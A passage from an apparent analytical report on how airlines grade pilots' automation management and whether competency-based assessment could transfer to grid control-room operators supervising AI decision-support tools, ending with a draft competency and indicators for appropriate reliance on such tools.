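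An airline can also make up for unreliable single grades by combining them. If one grade has a reliability of r, the average of k independent grades has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.5, the average of six grades has a reliability of 0.86. A pilot's record over a three-year programme of six modules could therefore be fairly dependable even if each grade was not, provided that different instructors gave the grades and the pilot's ability stayed much the same. The rule that sends a pilot for extra training after two consecutive 2s makes some use of this, but the most serious consequences follow from a single 1.

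### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers think airlines try too hard to make instructors agree. In *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots rated videos of poor, average and good performances on six criteria. Flight examiners, captains and first officers differed considerably in their ratings. In a follow-up, 18 pilots worked in pairs and explained their reasoning aloud as they rated, and the study concluded that the pilots had good reasons for differing. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014) make the same case in the title of their paper, *Good reasons for high variance (low interrater reliability) in performance assessment*.

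In *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?*, Weber, Roth and colleagues had three pairs of airline captains assess a captain and a first officer in two video scenarios. Some assessors gave different grades for the same or similar reasons, and others gave the same grade for different reasons.

The second pattern is a problem for any statistic calculated only from grades. Suppose two instructors both give a pilot a 2 for automation management. One thinks the pilot does not understand the mode, and the other thinks the pilot understood it but was distracted. Kappa counts this as complete agreement, although the instructors would send the pilot for quite different training. If they instead saw the same distraction and disagreed only about whether it deserved a 2 or a 3, their different grades would lower kappa, although they would probably give the pilot the same advice.

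There is also a strong argument for agreement between instructors. A pilot's grade should not depend on which instructor was on duty, especially when a low grade can stop them flying. Varied opinions also help only if someone hears them, and an ordinary session has only one instructor. Training programs should insist on agreement about whether a pilot is safe to fly and treat differences over causes as information, which instructors can discuss in concordance training. Ramsdale and colleagues recommend something similar, in which instructors grade anonymously and then hold an open discussion before anyone reveals the expert grades.

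Airlines would then need to record reasons as well as grades. Under the scheme Ramsdale and colleagues suggest, instructors select one or two key behaviours to explain a 1 or a 2, up to two for a 4 or a 5, and none for a 3. At the airline in their example, nearly 80% of captains would then have an automation grade but no record of what the instructor had seen.

### Nine competencies or fewer

If the nine competencies are distinct, a pilot's grade for one should not simply follow from the grades for the others. Researchers can test this with principal component analysis, which reduces a set of scores to a smaller number of combined scores that account for most of the variation. *An Input–Process–Output Model of Pilot Core Competencies* (2017) applied it to the competency scores from 2,560 airline proficiency checks, extracted four components, and arranged them into a model of how a team performs.

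The four components suggest that instructors were making more than one general judgement, but fewer separate judgements than the list of competencies implies. The result doesn't settle whether automation management deserves its own grade, because two abilities can rise and fall together across pilots and still need different training. The scores also came from proficiency checks, not EBT modules.

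Grades for different competencies can overlap for two reasons. One is that the abilities themselves depend on each other. EASA describes the competencies as a kind of pyramid, in which a pilot who controls the flight path well has attention to spare for managing workload, and then time to think about decisions. On this view, a pilot who struggles with the automation should also get lower grades for workload and decision-making.

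The other reason is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects the ratings of each quality. An instructor who finds a first officer sharp and likeable may grade their monitoring generously without having seen much of it. In the Navy study that *The NOTECHS+* summarises, correlations between the broad CRM skills indicated that instructors saw little difference between them. Automation management is particularly prone to this effect because monitoring leaves few visible signs, and an instructor who lacks evidence has to rely on something else, such as a general impression.

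Some of the advice to instructors may make this worse. Ramsdale and colleagues want instructors in video exercises to assess every competency, even those they are unlikely to observe. They also tell instructors to trust their professional perceptions and not to talk themselves out of a grade by looking for behaviours that fit. An experienced instructor's impression may well be right, but a grade that starts from an overall impression is less likely to separate one competency from another.

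In the airline's data, 66.9% of captains got a 4 for leadership and teamwork, but only 20.5% got one for automation management and 19.0% for manual control. Instructors were clearly not copying one grade down the form, which would be the crudest kind of halo effect. They may still have ranked the captains in much the same order on everything while applying a tougher standard to flying than to teamwork. The similar figures for automation and manual control would fit a single flight path ability, which bears on the dispute over grading the two separately, but they don't show whether the same captains earned 4s in both.

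Misclassification could also distort the automation grade. EASA found that procedures and knowledge, which new EBT instructors tend to blame for other problems, normally get the lowest grades when airlines first adopt a mixed form of EBT. Procedures also had the largest share of 2s in the airline's data, at 0.9%, while automation management had none. This could mean that the captains were better at automation, or that instructors recorded missed modes as missed callouts. EASA suggests checking such results against observations of ordinary flights.

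A better test would have two instructors grade the same pilots independently. If automation management is a distinct ability, instructor A's automation grades should match instructor B's more closely than they match A's grades for another skill, such as situation awareness. If the two instructors' automation grades correlated at 0.4, while A's grades for automation and situation awareness correlated at 0.7, the automation grade would depend more on who gave it than on how well the pilot managed automation.

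Ordinary training data rarely allow this comparison. *From signal to construct evidence* (2026), a study of student pilots in real light aircraft, used competency ratings from the one instructor on board each flight, so it could not estimate agreement between instructors. Its ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Bunching weakens all correlations, making it hard to tell whether a weak one reflects separate abilities or noisy grades. EASA reworded grades 3 to 5 partly to spread out the grades pilots received, after airlines reported that most got a 3 or a 4.

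### Whether the training improves flying

In their 2025 working paper for ICAO's Assembly, the United States and the pilots' federation IFALPA argue that nobody has shown ICAO's competency-based training to be as good as conventional pilot training. They point to "limited proof of concept" and "no comparative trials against conventional training". They contrast this with the multi-crew pilot licence, which ICAO accepted after a report on its risks and benefits, with specific measures to control the risks and a programme to test the licence in use.

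The paper also reports a survey that ICAO began in early 2023. Of the 67 countries that replied, 52% had not implemented competency-based training and 15.5% had implemented less than a tenth of ICAO's framework. Only 10%, or about seven countries, had implemented more than half. ICAO has 193 member states, so most did not reply. The survey covered safety-critical professions generally, not only pilots, so a country with good EBT programmes for its airlines might still have reported little progress. Slow adoption leaves few places to look for results, but it is not evidence that the method fails, since a country may hold back because it lacks trained inspectors.

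Airlines and training organisations said that one of their main concerns was having no process for collecting data on whether their programmes worked. They also used the competencies mainly to assess pilots and much less to train them, so a simple comparison between airlines that have adopted the method and airlines that have not might reflect differences in their grading forms more than differences in their training. Respondents reported that nobody had made sure that instructors' grades agreed. An informal IFALPA survey found similar worries, along with complaints that grading throughout a simulator session was too complicated.

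Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The United States and IFALPA note that some industry supporters expect the method to reduce training hours and increase the use of simulators, and they want organisations with such conflicts of interest to withdraw from the relevant ICAO panels. IFALPA represents the pilots being graded, but its proposal with the United States is still a good one. Countries would keep the current minimum hours for a licence, introduce competency-based training alongside conventional training, and extend it in stages as data showed that it worked. This would produce the comparison that the two sponsors say is missing.

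Supporters had made their case before the Assembly met. IATA states that EBT makes pilots more competent and confident in their jobs, and argues that traditional training records show too little about how well a pilot contributes to safety. EASA's *Update of the AMC & GM to Subpart FC of Part-ORO* (2021) assumes that competencies transfer to unforeseen situations, and cites a European research project on manual flying in modern airliners, which concluded that training competencies "could create more resilient flight crews". This is a plausible expectation rather than a result. EASA's impact assessment, which forecast a significant improvement in safety, was also written before European airlines could adopt the full version of EBT.

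French accident investigators recommended that recurrent training give more weight to assessing and maintaining pilots' ability to monitor. In response, EASA made monitoring, cross-checking and error management a training topic that pilots must cover twice a year. This ensures that pilots practise monitoring, but it does not establish that they monitor better afterwards. Higher simulator grades would not establish that either, because instructors know what training a pilot has had and their standards may drift.

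EASA also notes that crews are usually highly vigilant in training, so what an instructor sees in the simulator may not represent a routine flight. This is a minor problem for most competencies, but for automation management it affects what the grade is meant to measure, because complacency develops over hundreds of uneventful hours and is likely to disappear when an instructor is watching. A good grade shows that a pilot can monitor, but not that the pilot does so at the end of a long night flight.

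A controlled trial of monitoring training would be feasible, even though accidents are too rare to serve as its measure. An airline could randomly assign crews to training that emphasises monitoring or to its existing programme. Some months later, every crew would fly an otherwise uneventful simulator session in which one mode quietly fails to engage, and the simulator would record how long they took to react. If half the crews on the existing programme reacted in time, the trial would need about 170 crews in each group to detect an improvement to 65%, with 80% power and a 5% significance level. A large airline has that many. The trial would measure monitoring without relying on anyone's grade, though it would not prove that the training prevents accidents.

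Airlines could also test whether the grades predict performance, as ICAO's definition of a competency requires. IATA wants them to combine training data with the safety data they already collect from flights, which would let an analyst check whether pilots with low automation grades later make more mode errors. European privacy law complicates this. Ramsdale and colleagues explain that an airline can use personal data for a new purpose only if it has consent, a clear legal basis or a purpose compatible with the original one. Unreliable grades would also weaken any correlation with later performance. Under the standard model of measurement error, if a grade has a reliability of 0.6, that correlation cannot exceed √0.6, or about 0.77.

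Retraining can also make it harder to tell whether the grades predict performance. Airlines give extra training to pilots with low grades, and if it works, those pilots will fly as well as everyone else, so the grades will appear to predict nothing. An analyst could partly avoid this problem by comparing captains who got a 3 with captains who got a 4, since neither grade leads to extra training, and checking whether those with a 4 make fewer mode errors on ordinary flights.

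## Where the comparison between flying and grid operation holds and where it fails

Even strong evidence from aviation would be evidence about cockpits. Applying it to the grid means arguing by analogy: instructors can define, train and grade how pilots manage automation, grid operators supervise automation under similar conditions, and so assessors could do the same for them. The argument rests on six premises:

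1. Both groups supervise machines in a similar way.
2. Both can compare what the machine does with a known intention.
3. Both can take over from the machine.
4. An assessor can see or hear the supervision.
5. The equipment is standard enough for a grade to mean much the same in different places.
6. Data from real operations show which situations to put in the simulator.

If operators supervise, compare and take over differently from pilots, the pilots' list of behaviours describes the wrong job. Silent work, non-standard equipment and missing data are less damaging to the argument because they are practical obstacles that a company can partly remove with money and effort.

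### Machines that act and machines that advise

An autopilot flies the aircraft until someone disengages it, while most grid tools change nothing until an operator acts. NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning distinguishes three modes of operation: active control, in which the software operates equipment; co-pilot, in which it shares the work with the operator; and decision support, in which it informs the operator's decision. An autopilot is in active control, and most control-room tools provide decision support.

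Mistakes take different forms in the two jobs. A pilot who stops paying attention lets the autopilot carry on, perhaps in the wrong mode. An operator who ignores a good recommendation leaves a line overloaded, and one who accepts a bad recommendation must act on it, for example by ordering a power plant to cut its output. The six pilot behaviours mostly guard against inattention and poor choice of mode, and none of them describes rejecting a recommendation.

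Some equipment on airliners only gives advice, but pilots get little practice in weighing that advice. The collision-avoidance system displays an instruction to climb or descend, and pilots must normally follow it at once, even if a controller has told them otherwise.

However, automation does actively control part of the grid. Suppose a company has one line to its neighbour and is exporting the 500 megawatts it has scheduled, but the meter on the line freezes at 400. Automatic generation control computes a shortfall of 100 megawatts and signals the generators to produce more. Exports rise, but the reading stays at 400, so the program keeps raising output. An operator has to notice that generation is climbing with no effect on the reading and suspend the program, which is very similar to a pilot catching an autothrottle in the wrong mode.

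Alarms also resemble automation that acts, because operators can come to rely on their silence, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. A recommendation can also become almost automatic when time is short. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Energy Department, gives typical response times of five minutes for a severe frequency deviation and thirty for some voltage problems, while the most critical limits require immediate action. An operator who has five minutes to answer a yes-or-no prompt formally makes the decision, but may do little more than a pilot watching the autopilot level off. The first premise therefore holds for automatic generation control, fairly well for alarms, and least well for recommendations that the operator has time to consider.

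### Knowing what the machine should be doing

A pilot cleared to 6,000 feet can check the altimeter to see whether the autopilot has levelled off there. When a tool recommends a way to relieve an overloaded line, the operator may have no answer of their own to compare it with. Cassiadoro and colleagues list three main options: changing which plants generate, switching equipment so that power flows differently, and adjusting demand. Several combinations of these might work. Operators seldom use switching because their traditional tools do not analyse it, so they would have little experience to draw on in judging a new tool that recommended it.

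Written procedures give operators only partial guidance. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that some procedures give high-level direction and leave the rest to the operator's knowledge, and that several conflicting documents may apply to one event. The limits themselves can also be uncertain, because engineers often set them with one model of the network while the control room detects violations with another.

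But an operator can reject a bad recommendation without knowing the best one. If generation moves from plant A to plant B, the relief on a line is roughly

relief = ΔP × (s_A − s_B)

where ΔP is the amount moved and s is the share of each plant's output that flows over that line. Say a line with a limit of 800 megawatts is carrying 860, and a tool recommends moving 150 megawatts from A to B. With shares of 0.45 and 0.05, the relief is 60 megawatts and the line returns exactly to its limit. If the tool is working from an outdated network model and A's true share is 0.30, the relief is only 37.5 megawatts and the line stays overloaded. An operator who knows roughly how the two plants affect the line can see that the plan leaves no margin, and can run a study before giving the order.

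This is a reasonableness check, which the pilot framework puts under situation awareness. It puts choosing among workable plans, such as where to land with a sick passenger, under problem-solving and decision-making. Most of the judgement an operator needs therefore lies outside automation management.

Forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can know at noon whether a forecast of 3,000 megawatts of wind power at six o'clock is right. The operator can only judge whether it is plausible, by checking it against a second forecast, the weather map and the forecasting tool's recent errors.

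### Taking over

Every airline pilot can disconnect the autopilot and land by hand, and instructors grade manual flying as a separate competency. Similarly, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues, control-room staff accept a new tool only if, among other things, they can take manual control when it malfunctions. But according to the same report, losing a tool can leave staff less able, or unable, to perform certain tasks.

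Contingency analysis is the clearest example of a calculation that nobody can take over the way a pilot takes over the controls. If a company had to check 1,000 possible failures and an operator needed five minutes to study each one, the work would take more than 80 hours. NERC's standards require an assessment of the system at least every 30 minutes.

FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies jointly reviewed what operators do instead, and their staff visited nine control rooms. Calhoun and Thiry (2021) present the findings in *Real-time Assessments*. They advise companies to choose offline study tools and train operators on them, to agree with neighbouring companies what each will do, and to practise the plan in drills. They also advise setting a fixed time for operators to start the backup plan, such as 10 or 15 minutes after the loss. A company that waits 15 minutes has about 15 left before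 the next assessment is due.

The table lists what an operator can do when different tools fail. The fallbacks for contingency analysis come from Calhoun and Thiry. The fallback for the state estimator relies on NERC (2017) guidance that contingency analysis can start from a power flow case, a calculated picture of the network. The other rows follow from what each tool does.

| Tool that fails | What the operator can still do | What the operator loses |
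|---|---|---|
| Automatic generation control | Instruct power plants by phone | Corrections every few seconds |
| State estimator | Run contingency analysis from a power flow case | A current picture that fits the measurements |
| Contingency analysis | Study a few likely failures offline, or use the reliability coordinator's results | Coverage of all the other failures |
| Alarm summaries | Read the raw alarms | Speed, especially in a flood of alarms |
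| Recommended changes to generation | Choose a change and study it | Little, while operators stay in practice |
| Remote measurement and control | Send staff to substations and talk to them by phone | Most of the view of the grid |

The last row is the extreme case. After a cyber-attack on Ukraine's grid, FERC and NERC (2017) studied how eight companies that volunteered would restore power without their remote control and data systems.

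Pilots, too, take over only partially. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot still depends on instruments and computers, and when time is short the FAA often advises switching to something simpler. If taking over means moving to a simpler method that the person has practised, the grid's nearest equivalent to manual flying is working a shift on backup tools. The premise then holds for most tools, though the operator gives up more than a pilot does.

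Recommendation tools are currently the easiest to take over from, because operators made these decisions themselves before the tools arrived. That advantage may not last. IATA already worries that pilots' manual skills are fading, and a new operator who has only ever accepted or rejected recommendations would have no manual skill to fall back on. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in a whole career, yet must stay competent to do so.

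Deciding when to take over can be harder than taking over. According to FERC, the joint review also covered tools that had degraded without failing. Calhoun and Thiry ask how an operator can tell a data problem from a model problem, how to identify measurements that have stopped updating, and when the state estimator's answer is no longer good enough to use. These are questions about appropriate reliance, which operators faced long before language models existed.

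### What an assessor can see and hear

Many airlines have their two pilots call out mode changes, but a grid operator may read a recommendation, think about it and accept it without speaking. An assessor watching the operator would see the same click whether the operator had checked the recommendation carefully or not at all.

Grid operators do talk as they work, though. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that operators must communicate a great deal with other companies to do their tasks, and often depend on another company's staff. An assessor can hear an operator phone a power plant, give an instruction and have the other person repeat it. But the operator has usually decided what to do before calling, so the assessor seldom hears the reasoning behind the instruction.

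A utility could adopt the airlines' callouts if it chose carefully when to use them. At 1,000 alarms an hour, an operator would have to announce one every 3.6 seconds. A more practical rule would be to announce only the recommendations that lead to switching equipment or changing generation, along with the reason for accepting them. Callouts also require a listener who can object, which an operator working alone at night doesn't have.

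Software could also provide evidence by recording which screens an operator opened and whether they ran a study before accepting the tool's output. Like eye tracking in the cockpit, such a log can't show whether the operator understood what was on the screen. Most utilities may also lack a record of what the tool did, if the expert quoted by Wilden is right.

A grid operator's supervision of automation is less visible than a pilot's, but an assessor can make much of it visible in a simulator. Air traffic control offers a better model for this than flying does. ICAO's separate competency framework for instructors who train controllers on the job includes having trainees solve problems aloud and questioning them about their plans. Grid assessors could do both. However, an operator who has to explain every decision to accept a tool's recommendation will probably check more than usual. Talking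 aloud can therefore show that someone knows how to question a tool, but it is weaker evidence that they do so when nobody is listening.

### Equipment that differs and changes

A pilot qualifies on a particular type of aircraft, and two airlines that fly the same type can train in very similar approved simulators. The airlines' callout policies may differ, but the autopilot works in much the same way. Control rooms have no equivalent of an aircraft type. Each company has its own network, procedures and combination of software, so a good grade at one company is weaker evidence of how an operator would perform at another than it would be for a pilot.

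Simulators are also harder to use in grid training than in pilot training. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that grid companies prefer training simulators because they are realistic, but often find them difficult to maintain because building exercises and keeping the network model working take a lot of effort. Most exercises follow a script, and instructors can do little to make them easier or harder, so a novice and a veteran get the same exercise. An airline instructor can reset the simulator, change the weather or add a failure.

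Retrained models add a problem that airlines hardly have. Suppose a recommendation tool is wrong 5% of the time in storms, and operators get used to accepting nearly all its recommendations. If the supplier retrains the model and its error rate in storms rises to 20%, operators with the same habit will accept four times as many bad recommendations. A grade from before the change would then be misleading, as would one from a simulator running an older version than the control room. Calhoun and Thiry list awareness of changes and upgrades to the energy management system among the review's main areas for recommendations, so this concern also predates AI.

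Still, air traffic controllers manage without standard equipment. ICAO describes their competency framework as independent of equipment type and requires each organisation to adapt it. ICAO's *Manual on Air Traffic Controller Competency-based Training and Assessment* (2016) rejects a single training programme because air traffic units differ in their regulations, operations and technology. It treats conversion training, which prepares qualified controllers for a change such as a new system, as a separate phase with its own design. A utility could give its operators similar training after a major retraining of a model.

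A competency therefore does not require standard equipment. Without it, though, grades are harder to compare between companies, and assessment costs more because each company has to write its own scenarios and train assessors on its own systems. A large regional operator could probably afford that, but a small utility with a handful of control room staff might have to rely on them to assess each other.

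### Data for choosing scenarios

Airlines had two decades of flight and safety data to support evidence-based training (EBT). Grid companies also report events, but mostly those in which something visibly went wrong. At ERCOT (2026), control-room staff must email details of any listed event before their shift ends, and a brief report is due within 10 days. NERC has analysed 521 events involving energy management systems that companies reported through a voluntary programme between October 2013 and April 2019, about eight a month across the industry. According to Calhoun and Thiry, companies also report outages of these systems to NERC and the Energy Department on official forms.

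A scenario designer could learn from these records which tools fail, for how long and in what combinations. NERC staff have also examined event reports for human and organisational performance, a topic on the agenda of NERC's technical committee on reliability and security (*RSTC Agenda June 11 2024*, 2024). The reports are much less useful for designing exercises on appropriate reliance on a tool's advice. Those exercises most need cases in which an operator rejects a poor recommendation, or accepts one and no harm follows, but in either case there may be nothing to report.

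Observation could fill part of the gap. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how operators use study tools and make decisions in the control room, but one review cannot show how often something happens. Air traffic control has a method for that, the normal operations safety survey, in which observers watch ordinary shifts and record the threats and errors that come up. ICAO refers controllers' employers to it, and grid companies could copy it without waiting for a tool to cause an accident.

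The tools could eventually provide the most data. If a tool made 50 recommendations a day and 2% were wrong, it would produce about one bad recommendation a day, or 365 a year. That many examples of one kind of error would be valuable even to an airline. To use them, the utility would have to store the tool's inputs and the operator's responses, and pay an engineer to work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong. For now, the sixth premise holds for tools that fail outright but mostly not for tools that give bad advice.

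### How ICAO treats automation for controllers

Air traffic controllers are the closest comparison to grid operators in aviation. ICAO's framework for controllers has ten competencies, and automation management is not one of them. At least 11 of the framework's 96 observable behaviours concern tools, equipment or the accuracy of information, and ICAO spreads these over six competencies. The table paraphrases these behaviours.

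| Controller competency | Behaviours that concern tools or information |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Monitors the status of systems; verifies information and its interpretation; uses tools to follow and anticipate the situation |
| Traffic and capacity management | Uses tools to reduce delays and improve flight profiles |
| Communication | Checks what has gone into the system and corrects it |
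| Management of non-routine situations | Detects that a system has degraded; assesses the effect; follows the procedure for it |
| Problem-solving and decision-making | Uses tools to query other systems when looking for a solution |
| Workload management | Selects suitable tools; uses automated functions to improve efficiency |

ICAO did not give automation its own grade for air traffic controllers, even though their work relies heavily on software, and this counts against copying the pilots' model. A likely reason is that controllers have no autopilot. They separate aircraft by giving instructions themselves and use their equipment mostly for information, as grid operators do. Spreading the automation behaviours across other competencies also avoids some of the overlap that makes a pilot's missed mode change hard to classify.

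This arrangement could, however, make over-reliance on automated advice hard to spot. A controller might accept, without checking, every proposal from a tool that suggests ways to keep two aircraft apart. Under workload management, the controller would get credit for selecting tools and using automated functions. The fault would appear only under situational awareness, as a failure to verify information, and an assessor might not connect the two. None of the 11 behaviours mentions declining a machine's proposal. ICAO first published procedures for this kind of controller training in 2015, when tools that recommend actions were less of a concern than they are now. The framework is therefore better evidence that competencies can be defined for a control-room job than that supervising automated advice needs no separate grade.

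ICAO's 2016 manual (a second edition was published in 2022) repeats a licensing requirement that air traffic controllers know the "principles, use and limitations" of their equipment. For a grid operator, the limitations of a forecasting model would include the weather in which it performs badly.

### What transfers

The assessment method is the part of pilot training that transfers best to grid operation. ICAO uses the same steps for pilots and air traffic controllers, although the two jobs have quite different competency lists, so the method does not depend on having an autopilot or a standard cockpit. ICAO has extended the method to controllers, but that doesn't prove it makes them safer. The method is a sensible way for a utility to organise assessment, but its benefits are still unproven.

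ICAO advises authorities to give only provisional approval to an organisation's first competency-based programme for air traffic controllers until the first courses have gone well and the organisation has applied what it learned. PER-005-2 has no such step, so a utility would have to run its own trial and decide beforehand what result would make it stop.

The pilots' list of behaviours transfers much less well. Most of it would suit an operator watching automatic generation control, and coping with distractions matters in any control room. But for handling recommendations, the list is less useful than the pilots' separate check for gross errors and the controllers' behaviours for verifying information and recognising a degraded system. Neither framework covers declining advice for a good reason, so someone would still have to write that behaviour.

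None of the reliability figures transfer to grid operation, because they were measured on flight instructors grading pilots, often from standard videos and after training in a shared method. Utility assessors would be grading quieter work on less familiar tools, so a company should measure how well its assessors agree before using grades to keep anyone off shift.

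## A possible competency for grid operators and its indicators

By late 2026, no grid body, utility, laboratory or training company appears to have defined a graded competency for supervising decision-support tools, but control rooms are adopting the tools anyway. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of Germany's, has deployed GridOptions, an AI tool that gives operators context and recommendations. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes how renewable energy has created pressure for such tools by bringing operators more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and more information to follow.

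Operators can find general guidance on AI. CIGRÉ, an international association of power system engineers, finished a technical brochure in 2024 to inform operators about AI, including how it might help with data overload. *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post by the training company HSI, advises utilities to start small, build trust in the technology and train their people. Operators also have to know when not to trust the technology.

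### The nearest existing work

NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations recommends skills for operators to learn when they train with AI tools. A list of skills helps a trainer decide what to teach, but an assessor would also need behaviours to look for and a standard for judging them.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has come closer to assessing operators' thinking. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training in PNNL's simulated control room. In earlier work with four utilities, a trainer periodically asked operators what had changed on the grid, what it meant and what would happen next, then rated their situation awareness from 1 to 5. The researchers also sorted the operators' remarks into themes and found that situation awareness alone missed much of their thinking, because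 operators moved quickly from understanding a problem to planning a response. A competency that covered only situation awareness would therefore leave out how operators decide what to do.

PNNL is developing a 12-hour course in critical thinking. It starts with an unguided simulator exercise to show what operators can already do, and ends with a case study. Assessors check whether an operator found all the relevant information after an event, drew the right conclusion from it and could identify the assumptions behind that conclusion. These skills would help an operator judge a tool's advice, although they are not specific to AI.

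The laboratory's AI literacy training covers AI more directly, at a level that suits people without a technical background. Possible modules explain basic terms and teach operators to evaluate a model's performance, the quality of its data and its robustness to unfamiliar conditions. The training can be general or specific to one tool. In the tool-specific version, operators study part of the data used to train a model and compare cases it classified correctly with cases it got wrong. An operator might learn that an alarm tool often mistakes a failed sensor for a tripped line. This knowledge is useful, but the operator could still accept the tool's next mistake on a busy night. Fallon presented no results for these modules.

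### A draft competency

The idea that operators should learn to spot faulty automation is more than 20 years old. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which wrote the official report on the 2003 blackout, *August 14th Blackout*, urged NERC to require training for operators, their supervisors and IT support staff to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity", according to FERC's *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010).

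The draft competency below is an illustration, and no organisation has adopted it as a standard. It is called *supervision of decision-support tools* and is described as follows: "Relies on each tool as far as the evidence justifies, and keeps the grid secure when a tool is wrong or unavailable." The table lists seven indicators, each with the closest pilot behaviour in IATA's framework and a source from the grid sector.

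| Indicator | Closest pilot behaviour | Grid source |
|---|---|---|
| **Suitable conditions:** uses the tool in the conditions it was made for | OB 3.1, using suitable automation | PNNL's module on robustness |
| **Inputs:** checks the inputs that matter most to the result | OB 7.4, checking for gross errors | PNNL's module on data quality |
| **Independent check:** compares the output with an independent source, as far as time and stakes allow | OB 6.2, seeking accurate information; OB 8.7, cross-checking | Kroposki's account of operators testing an idea with a study |
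| **Disagreement:** notices when the tool and the system disagree | OB 3.6, monitoring automation | The Task Force's advice on abnormal automation |
| **Reasoned decision:** accepts, changes or rejects advice and gives the reason | OB 6.7, reviewing and adapting decisions (in part) | PNNL's measure of identifying assumptions |
| **System picture:** knows enough about the grid to carry on if the tool fails | OB 7.6, making contingency plans | FERC and NERC's joint advice to practise backup plans |
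| **Fault reporting:** reports tool faults and hands them over | OB 2.4, confirming that others understand; OB 8.9, managing failures | The Task Force's findings on communication with IT staff |

The reasoned decision has the weakest counterpart in the pilot framework, because OB 6.7 concerns pilots' own decisions and not a machine's advice.

### Three tests for the indicators

An indicator is useful if an assessor can observe it, good operators show it more often than poor ones, and it still makes sense after the company changes its automation tool.

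| Indicator | Can an assessor see it? | Does it separate good from poor operators? | Does it survive a change of tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable conditions | Only if the operator explains the choice or stops using the tool | Yes, but only in unusual conditions | Yes, once the operator learns the new limits |
| Inputs | Partly, from the screens the operator opens | Yes, if an important input is wrong | Yes, although the inputs will differ |
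| Independent check | Yes, when the operator runs a study or makes a call | Yes, if the operator checks selectively | Yes, if the check is still independent |
| Disagreement | Only when the operator says or does something | Yes, probably better than any other | Yes |
| Reasoned decision | Yes, if the operator states the reason | Only if the assessor judges the reason | Yes |
| System picture | Only through questions or by removing the tool | Yes | Yes |
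| Fault reporting | Yes | Weakly, since reporting a fault is easier than finding it | Yes, although the procedure may change |

All seven indicators still apply when the tool changes because they name no particular feature. "Checks the confidence score before accepting a recommendation" would be easier to observe but useless if the next tool had no such score. Because the wording is general, operators and assessors must learn what each indicator means for every new tool. If a supplier never explains which conditions a forecasting model was made for, assessors cannot fairly give an operator a low grade for using it in the wrong ones.

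The independent check needs the most careful wording, because an operator who checked everything would have no time left to run the grid. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the harm from following wrong advice and C is the cost of checking, including the delay. Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time and a study would catch 80% of its errors. If a wrong switching instruction would cause $500,000 of damage, the study saves $8,000 on average and is usually worth a few minutes. If the harm is only $1,000, the study saves $16 and the operator has better things to do. When frequency is falling, even a short delay may cost more than the study saves.

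No operator will do this calculation during an emergency, but it gives assessors a usable meaning for "as far as time and stakes allow" and shows why operators need to know a tool's error rate. The check must also be independent. If a recommendation tool and the contingency analysis use the same network model, both may assume that an open line is in service, so their agreement is weak evidence that the advice is safe. A phone call to the substation to confirm the line's status would be a better check.

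### Hard cases

An operator's response to correct advice can be harder to assess than a response to wrong advice. Suppose a tool recommends moving 100 megawatts of generation from one plant to another to relieve a line. The operator accepts within ten seconds without opening another screen, and the flow on the line falls back within its limit. If the tool has been right in all of 400 similar cases, its true error rate is probably below 0.75%, and the operator can easily reverse the move. Accepting the advice unchecked may then be good supervision, but it would be poor supervision if a storm had just brought down a line and the tool's network model might not yet include the loss. The result and the log could be identical in both cases, so the assessor would have to ask what the operator knew.

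An operator can also be right to reject correct advice. Suppose the tool recommends raising output at one plant, but the plant's staff phoned ten minutes earlier to say a pump was failing. The operator chooses a more expensive plant. The pump keeps working, and an engineer later shows the tool's plan would have been fine. The operator should still get credit, because the decision rested on relevant information the tool did not have. A colleague who rejected the same advice because of a general dislike of the tool should not get credit.

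The same reasoning applies to wrong advice. An operator who rejects all advice deserves no credit for rejecting the wrong advice. An operator who runs a sensible study, finds no problem and accepts the advice has supervised the tool well, even if the advice turns out to be wrong because of a fault nobody could have known about.

These cases show that appropriate reliance is difficult to use as a standard, because an operator has only the evidence available at the time and even excellent supervision will sometimes lead to the wrong choice. The indicators therefore describe how an operator reaches a decision. Over many decisions, operators who show them should follow bad advice less often without rejecting good advice more often. If they do not, the indicators are wrong and the company should change them.

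### Desired and observable behaviour

The United States and the pilots' federation IFALPA criticised ICAO for confusing what is desired with what is observable. Grid organisations could easily make the same mistake. Kroposki lists qualities that suit a control room, including a "reluctance to simplify", which means accepting that complex situations need nuance and depth. This quality is desirable in an operator, but no assessor could observe it during a shift.

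Two of the seven draft indicators are hard to grade because an assessor cannot see an operator notice a disagreement or hold a picture of the system. Suppose a tool forecasts 3,000 megawatts of wind power for the current hour while the meters show 2,400. If an operator looks at the screen and says nothing, the assessor cannot tell whether the operator has missed the gap or has seen it and is waiting for the next reading.

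Rewording the indicators as actions helps. "Notices when the tool and the system disagree" could become "when measurements contradict the tool, questions it, checks it or changes the plan". "Knows enough about the grid to carry on" could become "when the tool stops, names the most urgent problem and the next action". PNNL's trainer already asks operators to describe the state of the grid and rank its critical issues by priority. But, as with talking aloud, the question itself may prompt the operator to look.

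A measure can also be perfectly observable and miss what is desired. PNNL plans to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence. One of its measures is

content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of steps that match the ideal sequence, FP is the number of extra steps and FN is the number of missing ones. Suppose the ideal sequence has four displays. An operator who opens all four, plus two more to check a tool's advice, scores 4/6, or 0.67. An operator who opens only three of the four and checks nothing scores 3/4, or 0.75. The more careful operator gets the lower score. PNNL could avoid this by including the check in the ideal sequence, but somebody would first have to decide when a check is worth making.

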